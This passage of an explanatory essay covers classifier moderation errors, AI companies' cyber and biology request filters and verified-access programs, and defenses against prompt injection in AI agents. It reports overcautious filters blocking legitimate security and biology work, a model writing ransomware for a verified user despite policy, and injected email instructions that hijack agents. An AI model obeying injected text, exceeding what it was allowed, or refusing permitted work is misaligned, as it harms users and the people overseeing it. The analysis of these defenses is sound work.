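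But differences between the terms remained, and Vasserman's slides report only "mixed results" on real comments. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "French man" scored 3%. The fix depended on someone listing the right words in advance.

### What replaces Perspective

Perspective is still running, but its last day is December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* mentions falling demand for a separate toxicity tool and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

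No single service is taking over. Hartmann and colleagues discuss several alternatives:

- Detoxify, a free program that its developers trained on Jigsaw's public data
- OpenAI's free moderation service, which sorts content into thirteen categories
- guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are language models that classify text according to a written policy

Some website owners are turning to general-purpose language models, as users recommend in the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*.

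Newer moderation models still make the same mistakes as older ones. *Lost in Moderation* (Pohlmann, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate speech. They flagged too many replies that argued against hate and too many reclaimed slurs, which are insults adopted by the group they target, but they missed hate in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that moderators built on language models also had trouble with subtle hate speech and implicit bias.

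Newer evidence on dialect is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six language models the beginnings of AAE texts and compared how likely they were to continue in AAE or in standard American English. All six were generally more likely to continue in standard American English. The paper did not test moderation, so it doesn't update the 46.3% and 9.0% that Sap and colleagues measured.

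Perspective's errors may also have influenced the models that are replacing it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Hartmann and colleagues warn that such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ+ writing. If developers also use Perspective to test the trained model, they can't tell from the results that this writing is missing.

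### A father's photographs

The same problem arises with images, where mistakes have worse consequences. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes Mark, a San Francisco father who asked the newspaper not to print his surname. In February 2021, his young son's penis was swollen and painful. Mark took photographs to track the problem, and his wife booked an emergency video appointment for the next morning. A nurse asked for pictures for the doctor to review beforehand. Mark's wife sent some to her own phone and uploaded them to the health provider's messaging system.

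Mark's Android phone automatically copied the photographs to his Google account, where a classifier flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator would then have reviewed them. Two days after he took the pictures, Google disabled his account. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. Google was also his mobile provider, so he lost his phone number and couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. He explained the infection in an appeal, which Google rejected a few days later without giving a reason.

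Google also reported Mark to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as American law requires. Within a week of the photographs, San Francisco police had obtained warrants for everything in his account, including his searches, messages and location history. Mark learned of this from a police letter in December. The investigator had concluded that "no crime occurred", but had been unable to tell him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent the police report to Google and appealed again, but Google rejected the appeal.

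The photographs did show what the classifier was designed to find. The reporter, who saw them, called flagging them understandable because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. The mistake was about why Mark had taken them. Google's reviewers apparently looked for a medical purpose in the pictures themselves, since Claire Lilley, the company's head of child safety operations, said the reviewers had not detected a rash or redness. The symptom Mark had noticed was swelling. The best evidence of his purpose was the nurse's request, which was not in the pictures.

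Lilley gave another reason for keeping the account closed. A later review had found a video, six months older, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it and could no longer look at it, but he thought it sounded like a private family moment he might have filmed one morning. Google can set stricter rules for its customers than the criminal law does, so the police finding did not oblige it to restore the account. But Mark needed to know which rule he had broken, and Google didn't tell him when it first refused.

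The same thing happened to a father in Houston a day after Mark's troubles began. He had photographed his son at a pediatrician's request. The police quickly cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the doctor, but he didn't get his account back either. A customer support representative told him that sending the pictures to his wife through Google's chat service had broken its terms.

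### Known images and new ones

Google's classifier differs from an older method, which checks whether a file is a copy of a known illegal image. The best-known tool for this is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009. It converts known images of abuse into digital codes, then compares uploaded files with those codes. It can find a match even if someone has slightly altered the image.

A match is evidence of origin because it links the file to a particular picture that people have already examined. Reviewers can check that earlier judgment. A match leaves little doubt about what the file is, though it does not prove who put it in an account or whether they knew what it was. Google's classifier, introduced in 2018, estimates whether a picture that nobody has examined looks like abuse. Nobody had examined Mark's photographs before, so his explanation mattered much more than it would have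 after a match. Anyone who reports a flag to the police should say which method produced it.

Unlike matching, the classifier can help find children whose abuse nobody knows about yet. In 2021 the national center said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 "potential new child victims". This is an important result, but the figure is not a count of rescued children, and it included the two boys whose fathers had photographed them for a doctor.

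### Scale and the cost of missed abuse

Jigsaw justifies automated moderation by pointing to the people whom abuse drives away. Rieder and Skop report that the project grew out of meetings with women who had suffered an organized harassment campaign. Jigsaw also cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. Its chief executive, Jared Cohen, argued in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw’s AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* that toxicity disproportionately harms marginalized groups. The classifiers too often flag harmless comments from largely the same groups, so these groups are harmed both by the abuse that classifiers miss and by false flags.

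Moderators cannot read every comment, and reading abuse all day can cause them serious psychological harm. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of the comments in Perspective's 500 million daily requests were toxic, a classifier that missed one toxic comment in ten would let through 2.5 million a day. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless comments by mistake, it would raise 4.75 million false alarms a day. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more abuse through.

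This is a good argument for using a score to decide what moderators look at first, but a weaker one for ignoring a police report on appeal. An appeal concerns one person who has already supplied the evidence that the classifier lacked, and there are far fewer appeals than uploads.

### Separate scores from the same text

Developers have tried to divide toxicity into parts. Besides its main score, Perspective offers scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. In Vasserman's slides, "Shut up. You're an idiot!" gets 0.9 for toxicity but 0.4 for insult and 0.1 for threat. Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to politely hostile language with a dataset of about 44,000 comments labeled separately for qualities such as sarcasm, condescension and unfair generalization.

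Do these scores really vary independently? Some clearly can. Protecto's *Toxicity Score Examples*, a software vendor's guide, includes these results:

| Comment | Toxicity | Insult | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls someone dumb | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Threatens to kill someone who repeats a mistake | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Declares hatred of people from India | 0.80 | 0.03 | not shown |

The overall score is high in every example, but the other scores distinguish an insult from a death threat. A moderator might delete the insult and call the police about the threat. But a vendor picks examples like these because they are clear, so we can't learn from them how often the scores move together on ordinary comments.

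The scores probably overlap a good deal. Jigsaw calculated severe toxicity from the same ratings as toxicity, so the second score adds no new observation. Raters also judged the other qualities while reading the same comment, so their general impression of it may have affected every rating, a bias known as the halo effect. Jigsaw defined each quality in one sentence and, as Hartmann and colleagues note, never explained how the qualities differed from one another. In the survey of 17,280 people, those who agreed that a comment was toxic often disagreed about what kind of toxicity it was.

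The New York Times gave Jigsaw the reasons its moderators had recorded for rejecting comments over many years, which were better than new ratings. The reasons included spam, incoherence and attacks on the author of an article. But Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the newspaper, told Rieder and Skop that most of the rejected comments had the same tag, "inflammatory". He said the staff would probably have made the tags more specific if they had known they would become training data.

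Even when a classifier scores properties separately, its users often ignore most of the scores. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers tend to keep only Perspective's toxicity score and choose a threshold for it.

OpenAI's moderation service classifies content by what the writer is doing as well as by subject. For self-harm, it has one category for the subject in general, another for people who say they intend to hurt themselves, and a third for instructions. The distinction is useful because people who state an intent need help, while instructions need to be removed. But the intent category covers only intent stated in the text, so it can't detect people who hide theirs, and it would not have helped with Mark's photographs. Filters on cyber and biology requests to AI models can't detect hidden intent either.

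With a guard model that reads a written policy, a platform can specify that reclaimed slurs are allowed, or that quoting abuse to report it is not an offense. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, though it makes the definition of harm depend on whoever writes the policy. The model may still not follow the policy. A platform can check by giving it the same words in two contexts, one that makes them an attack and one that makes them harmless, and seeing whether the decision changes.

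## Filters that block risky requests to AI models

Someone who asks an AI model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix them or exploit them, and a correct answer would list the same flaws in either case. This makes the request dual-use, meaning that its answer would serve both legitimate and harmful work. The wording doesn't establish the user's intent or permission to test the system. Even "my" is weak evidence, since someone who stole the code could also write it. OpenAI gives this example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), where it concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered honest security work.

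As with toxicity scores, a biology filter that has only the text of a request can't distinguish scientists from people who intend harm, and those people have every reason to write like scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post from the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples of legitimate research that can look dangerous. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

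### The safety margin

AI companies screen requests with classifiers, which are often small AI models. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Because classifiers make mistakes near the boundaries, Anthropic also blocks a band of requests, called the safety margin, that are probably harmless but resemble risky ones. A wider margin stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5, a powerful model it released to the public in June 2026, a wider margin than earlier models.

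How wide should it be? Let *p* be the probability that a request belongs to a harmful project, *H* the harm done by answering such a request, and *B* the harm done by blocking a legitimate one. Blocking does less expected harm than answering when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or in other words when

p > B / (B + H)

If answering one attacker does as much harm as blocking 1,000 honest users, the filter should block a request once the probability that it comes from an attacker reaches 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Among requests at that cut-off, the filter blocks 1,000 honest users for each attacker it stops, even if its probabilities are exactly right. A blocked request can therefore be very weak evidence of bad intent, and an employer who treated an employee's blocked requests as a record of misconduct would be reading too much into them.

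Nobody knows *H* or *B* with any precision, but Anthropic's reasons for its launch settings follow this pattern. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else, so Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched the model. To reduce what users lose from each block, the system passes questions that trigger the biology filter to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filter.

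### Complaints and corrections in 2026

Users were already complaining about blocks before Fable 5. In April 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, people using its programming tool Claude Code filed more than 30 reports of blocks on apparently harmless material. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarizes an article in The Register, mentions prompts in Russian, teaching material on cybersecurity and work on the structure of biological molecules. These reports show the kind of work the filter interrupted, but we can't use them to estimate how often it was wrong, because they come only from people annoyed enough to file one. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security researcher Helton (2026) describes being blocked after asking for interesting patterns in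 the new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and security researchers objected within days. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team as saying the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that the system had redirected him to the older Opus 4.8 for his routine work on detecting and investigating break-ins.

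Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it expected some users to find them frustrating. It also said that fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to CSO. That figure is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to the experience of someone like Lee. If 4% of sessions concerned security or biology, the filters could interrupt every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

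On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology filter that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Its staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and consulted internal and external experts. They then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic expected users to have far fewer problems with questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes a user's joking complaint that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

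The 85% figure measures the drop in blocked requests, which would have been 100% if the filter had been switched off. It doesn't show how much misuse the new version misses, which is what matters. On that question, Anthropic said only that it had checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. It did not claim to have solved the dual-use problem. Fable 5 continued to send questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

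In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave a similar figure for cybersecurity, telling Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters. Part of the drop came from more precise filters and part from a new policy that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but still doesn't let it write attacks that use them. Elsewhere the post describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, but under the old policy the filters were supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities, so those blocks weren't false positives. The single percentage combines the effects of a better classifier and a more permissive rule, and a reader can't tell how much each contributed.

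### Checking the user as well as the text

Adjusting a filter can't supply facts that the text of a request doesn't contain. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore added checks on the person asking. Their design has four parts: a content filter, an identity check, tiers of access, and a list of uses that no tier permits.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a request for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in the web software React. Defenders write such code to check whether a repair works. An ordinary account received a warning or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a tool for finding affected versions. When the same request came from an account whose owner OpenAI had vetted, the model provided the exploit and its documentation.

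The model declined the next request, to run the exploit against a live website, even for the vetted account. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserved for users who pass stronger checks, built a tool for attacking the site and tested it on a local server. Within each comparison, the text of the request was the same. In the first, the model was also the same, and the answer changed because OpenAI had vetted the customer and relaxed its filters. In the second, the customer had passed stronger checks and the model was more permissive.

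This design deliberately lets a vetted identity compensate for ambiguous text. Its last part blocks prohibited uses regardless of who makes the request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's own scheme, prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. It also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", a rule that will mostly catch people who disclose their plans.

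Refusals can come from the content filter or from the model itself, and each has a different remedy. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported a test on advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% when OpenAI removed the filter for vetted defenders. The specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filter barely changed Sol's rate because the model's training still led it to refuse. These rates measure willingness to comply, but they don't show how many of the people who send such requests in practice should get an answer.

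### The two programs and their current terms

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. It checked the identity of individual users and ran an invitation-only program for researchers who needed more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with extra tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The program is now called Daybreak and has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorized attacks. OpenAI reports thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations.

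Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 in April. The program had a single access tier until October 6, when the company divided it into three. The upper tiers of both programs are for penetration testing and red teaming, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
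|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue, Red | Defense, Red Team, Specialized |
| Individuals may apply for | Blue | Defense |
| Individuals must provide | identity verification, a paid plan, a physical security key | government photo ID, a paid plan, sometimes a live selfie |
| Permission to test a system | users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test | in-house and government red teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance |
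| Deletion of all data after use | not included by default | not allowed by default, with some exemptions |
| Work for customers | not allowed; separate partner program | needs separate approval |

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn approved customers that the filters may still block permitted work. Blue users get fewer refusals on several OpenAI models, but on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red users do. Anthropic and the US government together review applications for Anthropic's Specialized tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic also runs a parallel Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists, and approval for one field leaves the filters for the other in place.

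### What a verified identity leaves open

Checking a passport or company registration gives evidence of origin, because it can show that a named person or firm holds the account. The programs then use this evidence and a description of the applicant's work as a stand-in for intent.

Criminals can also have respectable records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its models, describes a hacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the hacker had also broken into and extorted. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws, and Anthropic lists bug bounty hunters among the intended users of its Defense tier. If the claim is true, the payments were evidence of skill and past cooperation but not of good intent.

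Even after a successful check, an AI provider can be wrong about a request's origin. In the same group of cases, an attacker stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Such requests appear to the provider to come from the company. That risk is a good reason for some of the more tedious conditions in both programs, such as physical security keys and Anthropic's rule that Defense customers replace their access keys at least every seven days. OpenAI has also had to withdraw Blue access from some individuals because of a technical error in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

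Helton tested the program as an approved user. Anthropic had accepted the application for dual-use security work within a few days, and told Helton by email that writing ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock up files and demand payment, was still forbidden. Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway. This was one user in April, under the old single-tier program, so it can't show how well the October version works. But it is a clear case of a user's identity compensating for a request that should have been refused whoever made it. Helton compared the program with the checks that American banks must make on their customers, and found the verification "wasn't exactly robust".

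Account verification also doesn't establish that a user has permission for a particular test. A penetration tester may have a contract to attack one client's website on certain dates, but no right to attack another firm's. In Lampson's terms, a permission needs a party, an operation and an object, and account verification covers mainly the party. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that the right person approves every test, but a general promise in an application can't show that a test next month has been approved. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within scope. In its own demonstration of the live website, nothing in the request showed that the owner had agreed.

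OpenAI seems well aware of these distinctions. It wrote in its May post that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. Its abuse policy separately forbids dual-use activity with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. For now, the companies handle what they can't check in advance by monitoring use, keeping records and withdrawing access. Knowing who a user is helps more with this enforcement than with judging their character, because a ban is more effective when the user can't simply open another account, and an investigator who finds a suspicious request knows whom to ask.

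### Scientists whose work could serve a weapons program

Anthropic's September report also contains five biological cases, which are harder to judge than the criminal ones because the users were working scientists. Anthropic judged that their research could support the development of biological weapons, but said it was not claiming that they intended harm. It withheld their names, laboratories and countries. All the evidence comes from Anthropic, so outsiders can't check its reading of the work.

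In the first case, the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at escaping the immune system. Such research could help people develop vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic became more suspicious because a military institute was to carry out work that the application presented as civilian. This fact came from the document, but recognizing its importance required knowledge of the institute.

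The second researcher studied how bird flu adapts to mammals and, in Anthropic's words, worked in a "credible institutional context". Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two of its weakest, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. In the third case, the filter didn't intervene when a customer of a resold account had Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting a complete grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, though Anthropic noted that the same knowledge would help someone trying to strengthen one.

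The last two scientists used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims such as new painkillers. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these compounds were new. One scientist asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. This might have been concealment, or ordinary secrecy about unpublished or state-funded research.

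Anthropic could still act without deciding what these people intended. It banned the accounts in the last two cases because the users were in places where it doesn't offer its service. It could settle that question of authorization from account records. It is easy to confuse a lack of authorization with bad intent. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by listing the biological research among the malicious activities of "bad actors". Anthropic encouraged this reading by publishing the cases in a report on misuse.

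Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. But verification might not have revealed intent either, because an identity check checks for a credible laboratory, and some of these scientists appear to have had one. Anthropic itself cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Each of them could have passed an identity check and an honest interview about intent, so judging the program would have required knowing what its directors wanted.

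Affiliation is also an imprecise guide to risk. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Refusing everyone from such institutions would mostly stop harmless work, just as a filter with a wide safety margin blocks harmless sentences along with dangerous ones.

### New researchers and small firms

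Any system that asks for proof of trustworthiness favors people who already have some, and the evidence that Anthropic accepts for its Red Team tier shows how. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability, or with one of several professional accreditations. A smaller firm without these needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
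- public information about its services
- two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A skilled researcher who started a company in the spring can't meet the first condition. If she works alone, neither company will accept her application for its upper tier. The rules have some logic, since an established record is harder to fake than a promise and gives its owner something to lose. But they measure reputation, so they will exclude some honest newcomers and admit an established firm with a dishonest employee. Anthropic requires background checks for the upper tiers, which may reduce the risk from dishonest employees.

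OpenAI responded to the general worry in April, saying it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria, more automation and access for defenders "large and small". Its current terms are less clear-cut. One factor in a decision is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, which is hard to measure objectively and easier for a large company to show.

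Anthropic's answer is mostly its lower tier, Defense access, which covers analyzing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The company also says that everyday tasks such as reviewing code need no verification. Palmiotti's blog post should count as an everyday task, so whether Anthropic keeps that promise depends on how well the ordinary filter works.

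Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. At OpenAI, support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. By contrast, American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone a credit card.

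## AI agents that receive instructions from many sources

Even when an AI provider knows who its customer is, much of the text that reaches the model comes from someone else. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, which are programs that search the web, read email, change files or move money. The software around the model keeps the user's request, the model's own messages and every tool result in one list. Before each step, it turns the list into a single string of text. The model reads this text to decide what to do next, so it has to work out which sentences to follow as instructions and which to treat only as information.

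*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an order to send a message from the user's mailbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it uses the user's permission to read and send mail on behalf of someone who lacks it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in an email, because the user sometimes wants it to act on one, such as a request to set up a meeting.

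### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this problem, long before AI agents, in a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could choose the file where the compiler put its debugging notes. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

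The operating system correctly identified the compiler, which had permission to write to the billing file. But the compiler was acting for a user, and nobody checked whether that user had permission too. This could happen without bad intent, since the user may not have known what the file was.

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their permissions apart. Tymshare tried adding rules about who could open which file, until the conditions needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. It also added a command that let a program choose which of two permissions to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wants debugging notes gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but can't give it one for the billing file unless the user already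 has that capability.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk showed in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities alone don't prevent every confused deputy attack. They connected the problem to information-flow integrity, which concerns the data that may influence an action. This idea is more useful than capabilities for AI agents, because an agent can go wrong as soon as text from a stranger affects its plan.

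### One suspicion score for each text

A simple defense is a classifier that scores how likely each incoming text is to be an injection. The agent's software then removes any text that scores above a threshold. This is easy to add and can stop crude attacks.

The score is based on a message's wording, which doesn't establish whether the writer is allowed to give the agent instructions. Every invoice contains an instruction to pay, so a forgery with different bank details can look as innocent as the genuine invoice. A colleague who writes "ignore my last message and use this version" can look like an attacker.

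An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of injections and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Costa and colleagues point out that such filters offer no guarantee. Companies often ask the user to confirm each action, but people who see too many of these requests start approving them without reading them.

### Ranking who may give orders

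A developer can record who the text came from and give each source a different level of authority, instead of scoring the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in six levels. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level.

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | fixed rules in the Model Spec |
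| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds |
| Developer | the business building a product on the model, and some defaults in the Spec |
| User | the person using the product, and some defaults in the Spec |
| Guideline | defaults that context can override |
| No authority | tool results, quoted text, attachments, images and the model's own earlier messages |

The application, not the model, marks each message with its source. Anything at the bottom level counts as information, even if phrased as an order, unless someone at a higher level has delegated authority to it.

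A developer can let a source control one part of a model's behavior without letting it control the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a customer service model to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences, but not to let them affect anything else. The preferences ask the model to thank customers for shopping at the store and to grant any shipping discount the customer wants. Although both requests come from the same text, the model should thank the customer and refuse the discount, because the developer has delegated authority only over style.

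Users can also delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI wants the model to consider where such a file is and how much control the user probably has over it. The model should also ask before following instructions that could do serious damage, such as an instruction on a company wiki page to switch off two-factor authentication. In that example, the user had told the agent to follow the page, but an attacker had changed it.

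Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) makes a similar division. It uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to, which are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not obey them directly. When one copy of Claude manages others, it is a principal for them, but it should treat their replies as information rather than instructions.

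Anthropic also separates authority from accuracy. Claude may reasonably believe the output of a well-established programming tool and doubt a low-quality website, but it doesn't have to follow instructions from either. Anthropic's ranking of whose instructions take priority is looser than OpenAI's, since users keep some protections that businesses can't remove and Claude may refuse Anthropic itself. Claude may do so partly because people may pretend to be Anthropic, and it should be suspicious of unverified messages in the company's name.

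Both documents describe behavior that the companies try to train into their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. Even if the application marks a web page as having no authority, the model may still follow the page's instructions.

### Labels that ordinary software enforces

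CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, rely less on the model's judgment. They attach labels to data, and ordinary software checks those labels before the agent acts.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses two language models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and extracts facts from them, but it can't call tools or send instructions to the privileged model. This division comes from a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison.

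The division protects the plan, but an attacker can still corrupt the data that the plan uses. If the plan is to find Bob's address in an email and send him a report, an attacker can redirect the report by changing the address in the email. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The program that carries out the plan checks these labels before each tool call, and can refuse to send the report to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

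Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, decides what to do one step at a time. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records its permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

trusted + untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben, Cai} ∩ {Ben, Cai, Dee} = {Ben, Cai}

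Once the planning model reads something untrusted, all its later decisions count as untrusted too. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted results in variables. The model sees a name such as "email 1 text" and can pass it to another tool without reading the contents. Before any tool call with consequences, FIDES checks that untrusted text did not influence the decision to make it. If the call sends data out, FIDES also checks that every recipient may read that data.

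Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with matching attacks. Against a basic agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, 152 injections succeeded without any checks and none succeeded with them. This is partly because the researchers labeled as untrusted every data field that an attack in the benchmark used. A real company has to decide which fields to trust without knowing which ones attackers will use.

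The protection also reduced the number of tasks the agent finished. These are the completion rates when nobody was attacking:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent with the same checks. But a company that currently uses an unprotected agent would compare FIDES's 50% average with the 84% average in the top row. Part of the gap came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%.

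CaMeL's reported loss in task performance was much smaller. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and found that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks. The two designs used different models and policies, so these figures don't show which is better.

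Researchers were still extending CaMeL in late 2026. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to groups of agents that pass results to one another, and predicts that the design will prevent fewer tasks from being completed as models get better at planning. It will still prevent some, because some tasks require the agent to act on what a stranger wrote.

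### A genuine invoice

In a variation on the earlier example, the printer emails its accurate invoice for £8,400 with a request for payment, and the finance director has an agent that can make payments. FIDES's rules treat the director's messages as trusted and the email as untrusted. The outcome depends on what the director asked the agent to do.

If she asked for a summary of the morning's email, the agent should not pay the invoice. If it read the invoice and tried to pay, the software would refuse because untrusted text had influenced the decision. Refusing is right even though the invoice is accurate, because nobody with authority ordered the payment.

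Now suppose she writes, "Pay the printer £8,400 to the account we have on file, and use their invoice number as the reference." The payment, the amount and the account come from her. Only the invoice number comes from the email, and the agent can pass it in a variable without reading it. The company can write a rule that requires a trusted amount and account but accepts an untrusted reference, which allows this payment to go through.

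The request "Pay the invoices that came in this morning" is difficult because the director wants the printer to be paid, but the amount is only in the email. A strict rule therefore blocks a payment that is genuine, accurate and wanted. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks failed this way because the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

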